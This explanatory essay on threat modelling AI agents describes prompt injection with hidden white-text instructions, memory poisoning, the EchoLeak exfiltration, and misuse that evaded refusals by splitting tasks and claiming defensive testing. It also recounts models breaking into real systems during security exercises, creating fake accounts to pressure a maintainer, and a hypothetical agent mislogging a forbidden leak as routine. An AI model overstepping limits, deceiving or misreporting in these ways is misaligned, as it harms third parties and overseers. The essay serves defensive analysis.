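# The AI assistant as victim, tool and possible adversary in threat modelling

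## What does it mean for one assistant to be victim, tool and possible adversary?

An AI assistant is a language model with access to data and tools, so it can act for a user as well as answer questions. Developers usually call it an agent once it plans its own work and takes many steps without asking. Companies let such assistants read mail, search internal records, run programs and write to people outside the company, and any of these abilities can lead to harm. An outsider may deceive the assistant, the person instructing it may intend harm, or the assistant may do damage that nobody asked for because of something it learned in training.

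In threat modelling, a team writes down what a system protects, what can go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what to do about it. The usual methods were developed for components that go wrong only when someone attacks or misuses them. They are an awkward fit for an AI assistant, which could be a victim, a tool or an adversary.

### A purchasing assistant

A hypothetical manufacturer has given its purchasing department an AI assistant. The assistant reads the mailbox that suppliers write to and can query a file of bank details for every supplier the company pays. It can also run short scripts, for instance to compare invoices with orders, and send email from the department's address. Staff type requests in ordinary language, such as "go through this morning's mail", "find out why this invoice is late" or "write back to the supplier". A separate developer trained the language model inside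 the assistant and sells access to it.

The model produces only text. A surrounding program, called the harness, checks that text for requests to use a tool, runs the tool with the company's credentials, and adds the result to what the model reads next. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a software security non-profit, lists planning, memory and tool use as the typical elements of an agent. The purchasing assistant has all three, even if its memory covers only the steps of the current task.

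The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, divides responsibility among the developer of the model, the deployer who offers the agent to users, the users, the providers of tools, and the third parties the agent deals with. Here the manufacturer is the deployer, the purchasing staff are the users and the suppliers are third parties. The brief also repeats a warning from practitioners about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The purchasing assistant combines all three by design, because a purchasing clerk's job involves them.

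### Orders and letters in one stream

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens so far. Before each step, the harness therefore combines the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, the supplier's email and any rows returned from the file into one long text. The model receives a manager's order and a sentence from a stranger's letter in the same sequence, though a clerk would see a sharp difference between them.

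In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text in the assistant's input so that the assistant follows the outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat a form entry as data whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party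 tricks into using its privileges.

Researchers are trying to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A conventional model gives a token the same embedding in an instruction as in a document, so it has to infer from context which of the two it is reading. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the embeddings of all tokens that the software marks as data, turning the numbers pair by pair through 90 degrees, and then fine-tuned the models to learn the distinction. Averaged across their models, the success rate of hidden instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. A good share of the attacks still succeeded, though these were fairly small open models without safety training, so the figures don't show how often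 a commercial assistant would fail.

The method also needs software that can identify beforehand which text is data. That is workable for a program that only summarises mail. It is harder for a purchasing assistant, because suppliers often email requests that the company wants the assistant to act on, such as a request to resend an order.

### Threat modelling in four questions

Between 2006 and 2014, the security consultant Adam Shostack developed four questions that have become the common framework for threat modelling. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why each question is worded as it is.

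Teams often answer the question "What are we working on?" with a data-flow diagram of the system. Rectangles stand for people and systems outside the team's control, rounded boxes for running processes, drums for stored data and arrows for the data that moves between them. A dashed line marks a trust boundary, and nobody should accept data or requests that cross it without checking them. In a first sketch of the purchasing system, the suppliers are a rectangle, the assistant is a rounded box and the file of bank details is a drum. The arrow for suppliers' email crosses a dashed line on its way to the assistant.

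The answer to "What can go wrong?" depends on what there is to lose. No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* defines an asset as anything of value that requires protection. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to identify assets before they think about attacks, and to include less tangible ones, such as users' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. The manufacturer would list the bank details, its credentials, its money and its standing with suppliers.

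Shostack chose this wording over "What's a threat?" partly to keep teams from arguing about terminology, but it also happens to cover a component that goes wrong without an attacker. Common practice is narrower than the question. OWASP describes threat modelling as analysis "from an adversarial perspective", and notes that established methods such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, are rooted in traditional cyber vulnerabilities.

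The answer to "What are we going to do about it?" need not be a technical fix. The manufacturer could block attachments to unknown addresses, remove the assistant's access to the file, insure against the loss, or accept the risk. The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, softens this to a "good enough" job.

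### One leak, four stories

Suppose a company's entire supplier file leaves the company as an email attachment. The mail log shows a single message from the purchasing department's address to an outside address.

Perhaps an email arrived that morning that looked like a routine query about an unpaid invoice. Below the signature, it contained instructions in white text on a white background for any AI system handling the message to send the current supplier file to an auditor. An employee asked the assistant to deal with the mail, and the assistant read the hidden text along with everything else and followed the instructions. The Frontier Model Forum describes much the same attack on an email agent, in which the attacker steals the user's private messages.

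Alternatively, there was no such email. An employee who had found a buyer for the bank details asked the assistant to export the file and send it to a private address, citing a year-end reconciliation, and the assistant complied.

Now suppose that all the people involved are honest. The developer had trained the model partly by rewarding it for closing queries, and the model learned a tendency to close them by any available means. Dozens of payment queries were waiting. The assistant found an outside matching service that could settle them overnight and sent it the file, which the company's standing instructions forbid. The assistant's working notes mention the ban, but its log entry describes the message as a routine enquiry.

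A more mundane possibility is that the assistant misunderstood an employee, who wrote "send Harlow the bank details we have, so they can check them". The employee meant Harlow's own details, since Harlow is a supplier, but the assistant took the phrase to mean the file.

| Case | Where the harmful intention lies | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Victim role | With an outsider, who deceives or alters the assistant | Acts against the people it serves |
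| Tool role | With the user | Carries out the user's request |
| Adversary role | In aims or habits the assistant acquired in training | Takes a harmful action that no attacker and no user asked for |
| Error | Nowhere | Misunderstands, or lacks the competence for the task |

When applied to the assistant, "intention" means that something in the trained system steers behaviour towards the harmful act. It does not imply malice or subjective experience.

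Sorting risks by intention is already established. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, groups them by "which actor, if any, has bad intent", on the grounds that bad human actors and bad AI actors call for different countermeasures. In misuse the user is the adversary, in misalignment the AI is, and in mistakes nobody is. The paper is mainly concerned with harm on the scale of humanity, though the grouping is intended for AI harms in general. None of the paper's risk areas covers an outsider who acts through what the assistant reads, such as whoever wrote the white paragraph in the purchasing department example, so the victim role is added to cover that case.

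Keeping error apart from the other three stories is useful in practice, even though the file is gone in all four. Shah and colleagues argue that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk. An assistant that has misunderstood a request isn't trying to get round a new rule. If it had to show the employee a line reading "recipient: Harlow; records attached: 412" before sending, the employee would catch most mix-ups of the Harlow kind. But the employee with a buyer would click to confirm, and an assistant bent on closing queries might send the records in batches too small to trigger the check. Similarly, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* separates an agent that "drifted on its own" from one pushed by an outside instruction, because a team would build different controls for each.

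The border between error and the adversary role is the least clear. Shah and colleagues draw it by asking whether the cause of a harm was extrinsic or intrinsic to the AI system. If a system jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and has no information that they are at one, it has made a mistake, because the cause was a missing fact outside the system. If the cause lies in the system or its training, they count the harm as misalignment, even when the model could not put that cause into words. By this test, the Harlow leak is an error if nothing available to the assistant showed that the request covered only one supplier. If training had rewarded thoroughness until sending too much became a habit, the same leak would belong in the adversary role, even though the assistant was not scheming. "Adversary" sounds too dramatic for that case, but the remedy is different, because supplying the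 missing fact would correct a misunderstanding but not a habit.

Other writers define these categories differently. The Frontier Model Forum uses "misaligned agent actions" for any consequential action outside the agent's intended scope, including actions that result from prompt injection or from small errors that compound. Readers therefore have to check what "misaligned" covers in each document.

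### Whose assets?

"All threat modeling is done from a perspective", Shostack writes, and the assistant's role depends on that perspective. The table above uses the manufacturer's. From the dishonest employee's perspective, the assistant worked perfectly when it exported the file. The suppliers whose account numbers were in the file would see little difference between the four stories, because in each one a customer's system disclosed their details.

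The company can also be the wrongdoer. Suppose its management tells the assistant to send suppliers false payment confirmations so that it can delay paying them. The company's threat model will not list this, because the company ordered it. To the suppliers, the assistant is now an attacker's tool, and to the model's developer, this is misuse. Shah and colleagues measure both misuse and misalignment against the developer's intent, which is a more natural choice for people who work at a developer than for, say, a pump manufacturer.

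Even the adversary role depends on the observer. Suppose the developer has trained its model to report suspected fraud, and the assistant notices the false confirmations and sends the supplier file to a regulator. The developer intended this behaviour, but management would class the assistant as an adversary in the company's threat model, because its training led it to disclose a confidential file without being asked.

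*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) organises its research plan by what is being protected: the agent from outsiders, the assets and goals that a user has entrusted to the agent, and third parties from malicious agents. A team that has not decided which of these problems it is working on can argue for a long time about whether the assistant is a victim or a culprit, because each answer can be correct for a different problem.

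### Why ordinary software seldom raises the third case

*Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025) compares two ways of entering Barcelona's public holidays in a work calendar. A script downloads the dates from the Catalan government's website, logs in to the calendar and types them in. An AI agent receives the request in a sentence, opens a browser, finds the dates and asks to use the person's credentials.

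If the script sent those credentials to a stranger, an investigator would look for a bug, for tampering, or for a line that a dishonest programmer had put there. People wrote every step, so any bad intention behind a step is theirs. The agent's model, however, composes its steps as it goes, out of dispositions that training left behind. Its developer chose those dispositions only indirectly, by choosing what to reward and which examples to show. Shah and colleagues name two ways that training can go wrong. In specification gaming, the reward or the training data favours something the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a goal that fits everything it saw in training but diverges from the intended goal in a new situation. Either could produce a tendency to close queries whatever the consequences.

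Older learning systems can also acquire unwanted aims, and Shah and colleagues give many examples of specification gaming across different types of AI. The narrow output of these older systems usually limits the damage. A program that has learned to rank films badly can only show someone the wrong film. The purchasing assistant has a mailbox, a scripting tool and the company's credentials, so it could act on an unwanted aim in many more ways.

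Some threat models for agents still assume that a component has no aims of its own. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, puts the language model's weights in the trusted computing base, the parts the analysis assumes will behave well, alongside the hardware and the operating system. That is reasonable for a study mainly of outside threats, but such a model cannot include the assistant that sends the file to close its queries. A request for information from NIST, the US standards institute, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, does allow for that case. Alongside models that encounter adversarial data and models that someone has poisoned, it lists models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", though its examples do not include the employee with a buyer for the bank details.

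## How does deceiving an assistant differ from misusing it?

The sender of the email with white text and the employee who has a buyer for the supplier file both use a lie to get the file out of the company. The sender disguises the email as part of the day's business, and the employee invents a year-end reconciliation. The presence of a lie therefore doesn't show which role the assistant is playing. It is more useful to ask who gives the harmful instruction, whose authority the assistant uses to carry it out, and who is hurt.

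In the victim role, the instruction comes from an outsider who has no right to direct the assistant. The assistant acts on it using access it holds on the company's behalf, and the company and its partners bear the loss. In the tool role, the instruction comes from the user, whose requests the assistant normally carries out. That user may be abusing access granted by an employer, or may be using their own assistant against strangers, who then bear the harm. A rough test is whether the full log would surprise the person who typed the request. It would appal an employee who only asked the assistant to deal with the mail, but an employee who was using it to sell company data would already know what the log contained.

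### The compiler and the billing file

The idea of the confused deputy comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A system directory at Tymshare held a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file in the system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

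A user once named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing data.

The compiler held some authority from the user who ran it and some from the company that installed it. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority it was using. *Confused deputy*, an entry from the GNU free software project, describes this problem as a possible consequence of separating designation from authorisation. At Tymshare, the user designated the file and the compiler's licence authorised writing to it, without anyone stealing a password or breaking a rule of the operating system.

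Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. Users who want debugging output then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't give one to the compiler.

### From a file name to a letter

Indirect prompt injection, in which the outsider's text reaches the assistant through material it processes for someone else, follows the same pattern. The outsider who wrote the white text cannot open the supplier file. When an employee's honest request leads the model to read that text, the model generates calls to read the file and email it, and the harness executes both with the company's credentials. Every permission check passes because the assistant is allowed to read the file and send mail.

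A deceived assistant differs from Tymshare's compiler in two important ways. The compiler's user controlled only one input to a fixed task, and the compiler went on compiling. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email can replace the task altogether, so that an assistant reading a query about an invoice starts exporting bank details. The compiler's user was also a legitimate caller who supplied an illegitimate file name, whereas the attacker hasn't called the assistant, since the employee did that.

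Capabilities are also harder to apply to an assistant than to a compiler. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a security vendor, predicts that AI agents will create many more confusable deputies and recommends capabilities as the solution. They would narrow what an assistant could reach. But each argument to the compiler had a known source, because the user typed the file name and the engineers wrote in the location of the statistics. The purchasing assistant composes an address and an attachment from everything in its stream. A supplier's new address might come from the employee, the file or the email, and once the model has put it into a request to send mail, the mail tool receives only an address. The model cannot reliably identify whose request it is serving because, as David C says, it has no internal separation between instructions and data. A capability system would need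 a record of where each part of a request came from, which the model does not supply.

The compiler would also have overwritten the bills every time, whereas a model may ignore a hidden instruction in a hundred runs and follow it in the next. A team that tries an attack once and sees it fail has therefore learned little about whether the attack can succeed.

Asking an assistant to look for threats exposes it to the same attack. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, found that attackers could use prompt injection to hijack agents whose users had asked them to check third-party code for security problems. Similarly, an assistant that screens a manufacturer's mail for fraud has to read text written by fraudsters.

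### Poisoned memory

Suppose the manufacturer lets the purchasing assistant keep notes from one task to the next. Someone posing as a supplier sends an email asking the assistant to remember that the supplier has changed banks. The assistant writes the new account number in its notes. Three weeks later, an employee asks where to send a payment, and the assistant gives the account number from its notes.

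In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information or instructions in something the assistant will consult later. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a version of this against ChatGPT. A malicious web page caused instructions to be stored in the long-term memory of ChatGPT, which then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server.

Memory poisoning fits Hardy's pattern less closely than an ordinary injection does. At Tymshare, the command that contained the bad file name also caused the damage. With memory poisoning, weeks may pass between the hostile message and the damage. On the day of the payment, the assistant acts on its own note, which may no longer include the sender's name, so an investigator who searches that day's mail will find no hostile message. A single successful poisoning can also affect every later task that uses the note, whereas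 an ordinary injection affects only the task it interrupts.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs described an indirect injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers employees' questions from their mail and documents. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

The attacker emailed an employee instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. The employee did not have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the email's instructions and wrote confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's software then automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on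 its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

Copilot read only documents that the employee was entitled to read, and the attacker needed nobody's credentials. Ordinary software that loads images automatically carried out the last step without the language model, acting as a second deputy. It had loaded images this way for years before anyone connected it to an AI assistant.

### How often injection succeeds

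The security site SnailSploit describes an early study by Yi and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who tried indirect injections on 25 language models in five kinds of application. All 25 were vulnerable, and the more capable models tended to be more so, with a correlation of 0.64 between general ability and attack success. Models that were better at following instructions were apparently also more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

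Developers have since trained models to resist, and the best figures are now much lower. They appear in system cards, where developers report their tests of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives unusually detailed results. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a later upgrade to that model.

One test uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It draws on public competitions in which participants tried to hijack agents, described in a paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that transferred well from one model to another, across 37 scenarios with aims such as stealing private data or triggering payments. Other tests in the card use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained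 on the test scenarios themselves, against earlier Claude models. The safeguards in the last column are mainly probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test adds a check on the model's outgoing actions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Scenarios and attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 scenarios, up to 15 attempts | 0.1% after 1 attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
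| Coding, original Shade attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer's screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
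| Browsing | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on the most resistant model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 9.2% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with between 24% and 53% for most others. Progress has been fast in some settings. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer's screen without safeguards succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. In the similar September test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios.

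The two coding rows show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. With the same model and the same 40 scenarios, a better-trained attacker raised the rate from about 9% to 57%. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test, since a real attacker does not know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each new attempt. That is fair for an attacker who has to keep trying one company, but it is less reassuring for email, where, according to the same card, an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes. If each message had a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since some set-ups resist every attempt and others fail repeatedly, but a rate that looks negligible to one company can still be worthwhile for an attacker.

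To prevent misuse, Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, the filter diverted about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In this test, a safeguard against misuse made the assistant easier to deceive. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the same kind of diversion made no noticeable difference.

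OpenAI publishes separate figures for direct injection, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect injection, in which the instructions are in material that arrives through a tool. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time in August 2026, and indirect ones 3.77% of the time. The two categories roughly correspond to attacks by users and attacks by outsiders.

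Pasted text blurs the line between deceiving an assistant and misusing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but says the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says the weakness lies in text that staff paste into their own messages. If an honest purchasing clerk copies a dishonest supplier's letter into the request box, the harness labels all of it as the user's words. The assistant is still the victim, because the letter's author is deceiving it, but a defence that distrusts only text that arrives through tools would miss the attack.

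### When the user is the attacker

The best-known case of an assistant used as a tool is a spying operation that Anthropic described in November 2025. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and traced it to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

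People chose the targets and built a framework around the model. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The model also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to spend time checking its findings. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is shrinking, since in Anthropic's September 2026 tests Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards) was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

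Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got round this by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless in isolation, and by telling Claude it was running defensive tests for a security company. They deceived Claude too, so it was arguably a victim. But an outsider who injects instructions, as with the white text, hides whose instructions they are, whereas the operators hid what their instructions were for. A perfect record of where each sentence came from would have exposed the white text, but in the operators' case it would have shown only that Claude's instructions came from its user, which was true.

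Developers also test for this kind of misuse. Anthropic gave its models the tools of Claude Code and 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, along with 61 permitted ones, such as analysing the results of a security test. It ran each request ten times, without the extra safeguards of the released product. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. Anthropic reported that, of the models it compared, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted requests most often and refused malicious ones least often.

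Such scores depend on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, found that the model cooperated with misuse less than any other model in an automated behavioural audit. But Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate of the four models in the September coding test. Mythos 5.1 refused more in that test, but according to the September card, it is somewhat readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify, which is the approach the spies used.

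Refusal matters because the model is capable of doing what it refuses to do. In another of the September tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran simulated influence campaigns on social media. It scored 29.5 out of 32 for a campaign to discourage voters. The fully trained version refused to take part.

### Why restricting access does little for the people outside

The obvious precaution is to restrict the purchasing assistant's access to the supplier file. That would reduce the damage from both the white text and the employee with a buyer, because in both cases the company is harmed by losing something it holds.

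Much misuse does not depend on giving the assistant confidential data. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to write to a supplier's other customers, in the supplier's name, with a new account number for their payments. The assistant needs only a plausible writing style and a way to send mail, both of which its ordinary job requires. Removing its access to the supplier file would not prevent the fraud, and the losses would fall on companies that are not on the manufacturer's list of assets. The spies are a clearer example. They ran the agent for their own purposes, and the valuable data belonged to their targets, so they had no reason to restrict the agent. Anthropic could restrict it, and it closed the spies' accounts and notified the affected organisations.

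A developer that tries to stop people who misuse an assistant will also block honest people unless it can tell them apart, because both make the same requests. A security tester hired by a bank to attack its network will ask an agent to find weak points and try stolen passwords, in the same words a thief would use. An auditor at a manufacturer might request a fake invoice to see whether staff would pay it. These requests differ from a thief's in that the bank or manufacturer has agreed to them. The conversation alone can't establish that agreement, because a thief could also claim to have it.

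The refusal scores above don't show whether a model can distinguish a tester from a thief who asks for an identical scan. The test used different requests for the malicious and permitted cases, so a model could score perfectly by recognising malware.

Anthropic works around this problem by checking the customer. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement. The judgement is then made by people who can examine an organisation's identity and purpose, rather than by the model, which sees only text. The safeguards also affect honest users without such approval. When Anthropic launched the first version of Fable in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*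 (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Vetting an organisation also does nothing to stop a dishonest person inside it, such as the employee with a buyer, who works for a respectable manufacturer.

### An honest assistant or an honest user

A threat model that treats the assistant as a victim assumes that it is honest but can be deceived, and that it would serve the company well if it could tell the company's words from everyone else's. On that assumption, a good defence makes the assistant more loyal to its user and more suspicious of what it reads, and a perfectly loyal assistant would be safe.

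When the user is dishonest, that same loyalty to the user causes the harm. A threat model for the tool role assumes that the assistant is obedient and the user means harm, so the user has to be stopped by the assistant's own refusal, a filter, or a colleague who must approve the message. An assistant that never mistook a supplier's text for an employee's request would still export the file whenever an employee who had a buyer for it asked.

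Under either assumption, a person wrote the harmful instruction, and a team that traces it back far enough will find that person. But nobody gave a harmful instruction to the assistant that sent the supplier file to a matching service.

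## What grounds are there for listing the assistant itself as an adversary?

The manufacturer's records show that the assistant broke a standing rule by sending the supplier file to a matching service, mentioned the rule in its working notes, and logged the message as a routine enquiry. They don't show why it did this, and only some of the possible reasons justify treating the assistant as an adversary.

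The assistant may have made an error. Perhaps it mistook the matching service for one of the company's own systems and so thought the ban on sending the file outside did not apply. Or it may have been reckless, giving the ban too little weight because the service could clear the queries that an employee had asked it to clear.

Gaming of a training reward, which Shah and colleagues call specification gaming, would look much the same. If the developer's scoring program counted a query as settled once it was marked "closed", the assistant might send the file because that closes dozens of queries overnight, whether or not suppliers are paid correctly. Or it might be deliberately working against the people in charge, for example by leaking the file to discredit a manager who plans to replace the assistant.

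The possible causes of the message differ in what would have stopped it. Supplying the missing fact stops an error. A timely reminder of the rule, or permission to leave a query open, may stop a reckless assistant. Reward gaming requires a change in training, which only the developer can make. A team can't rely on any of these measures against deliberate opposition, because the assistant would treat a correction as another obstacle.

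The adversary role covers recklessness, reward gaming and deliberate opposition. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

### A million coding tasks

The best evidence of what usually goes wrong comes from ordinary work. Google DeepMind built a prototype monitor that reviews records of coding agents' completed work and passes suspicious events to people. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that the team analysed a million tasks and classified each flagged event against a list of hostile tactics. Most flagged events did not come from adversarial intent. Often the agent had misread something or was too eager to achieve the user's goal.

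This suggests that a manufacturer should expect many mix-ups like the Harlow one for every case like the matching service. But the announcement doesn't give the number of flagged events or the split between misreading and overeagerness. That split matters because misreading is an error, while overeagerness is a mild form of recklessness. The announcement also doesn't describe the events that fall outside "most".

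### Four break-ins during security exercises

The best-documented cases of recklessness come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during such exercises. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe.

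In all four cases, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions did not list the systems the model could attack, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off, as is standard for these tests. The models therefore started with an order to attack and a false belief from their testers. If they had simply acted on that belief, the incidents would count as errors.

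Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, planning to publish a malicious software package under a name that a fictional employee would install. It spent most of the run looking for an email address and a phone number to register with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and at one point tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Fifteen outside systems, apparently all belonging to security firms that scan new software, installed the package. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a firm's live database.

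There was plenty of evidence that the model was on the real internet. When it met the repository's protection against bots, it wrote in its reasoning that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it wrote that uploading to the real repository would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that everything was simulated. When the security firms' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors. Anthropic's researchers later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same results one at a time, without the history of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning in about 1% of steps.

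The researchers also reran the model many times from the point just before it committed to its plan, after adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. This is hard to explain as a simple mistake, because correcting a mistake should change what the model does next. The model stopped uploading by that route only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of reruns.

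Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the model showed biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and recklessness, being willing to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of the incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. By September, the company considered that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

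The other three incidents were milder, and two of them began with a task that had become impossible:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, downloaded users' details and deleted an account. In reruns with a notice that access was forbidden, the share in which it touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.
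- An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It decided that the internet was a sealed replica, broke into a neighbouring system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. That was partly luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime broke into an outside organisation's machine.

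When the researchers offered the internal model a way to end the task without penalty, it took the offer every time within four turns of losing its target. Its persistence therefore looks more like the result of having no way to stop than like hostility. Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four incidents. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described their question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic treats this difference as a weak sign that something besides the evidence shaped the answers.

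The most practical finding for a company that relies on written rules is that a reminder had less effect once the model had taken more turns. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The purchasing assistant reads the ban on sending out the supplier file at the start of its stream, so by the fortieth payment query, many turns have come after the ban.

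### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

The finding of no concealment does not cover a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access for its own exercise. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

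AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled this, but it also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", the news site The Record reported. The deception was aimed at a stranger and served the exercise, so it is still far from a model working against the people who run it, though the difference might not matter to the maintainer.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other providers behaved similarly, so a fault in one product doesn't explain it.

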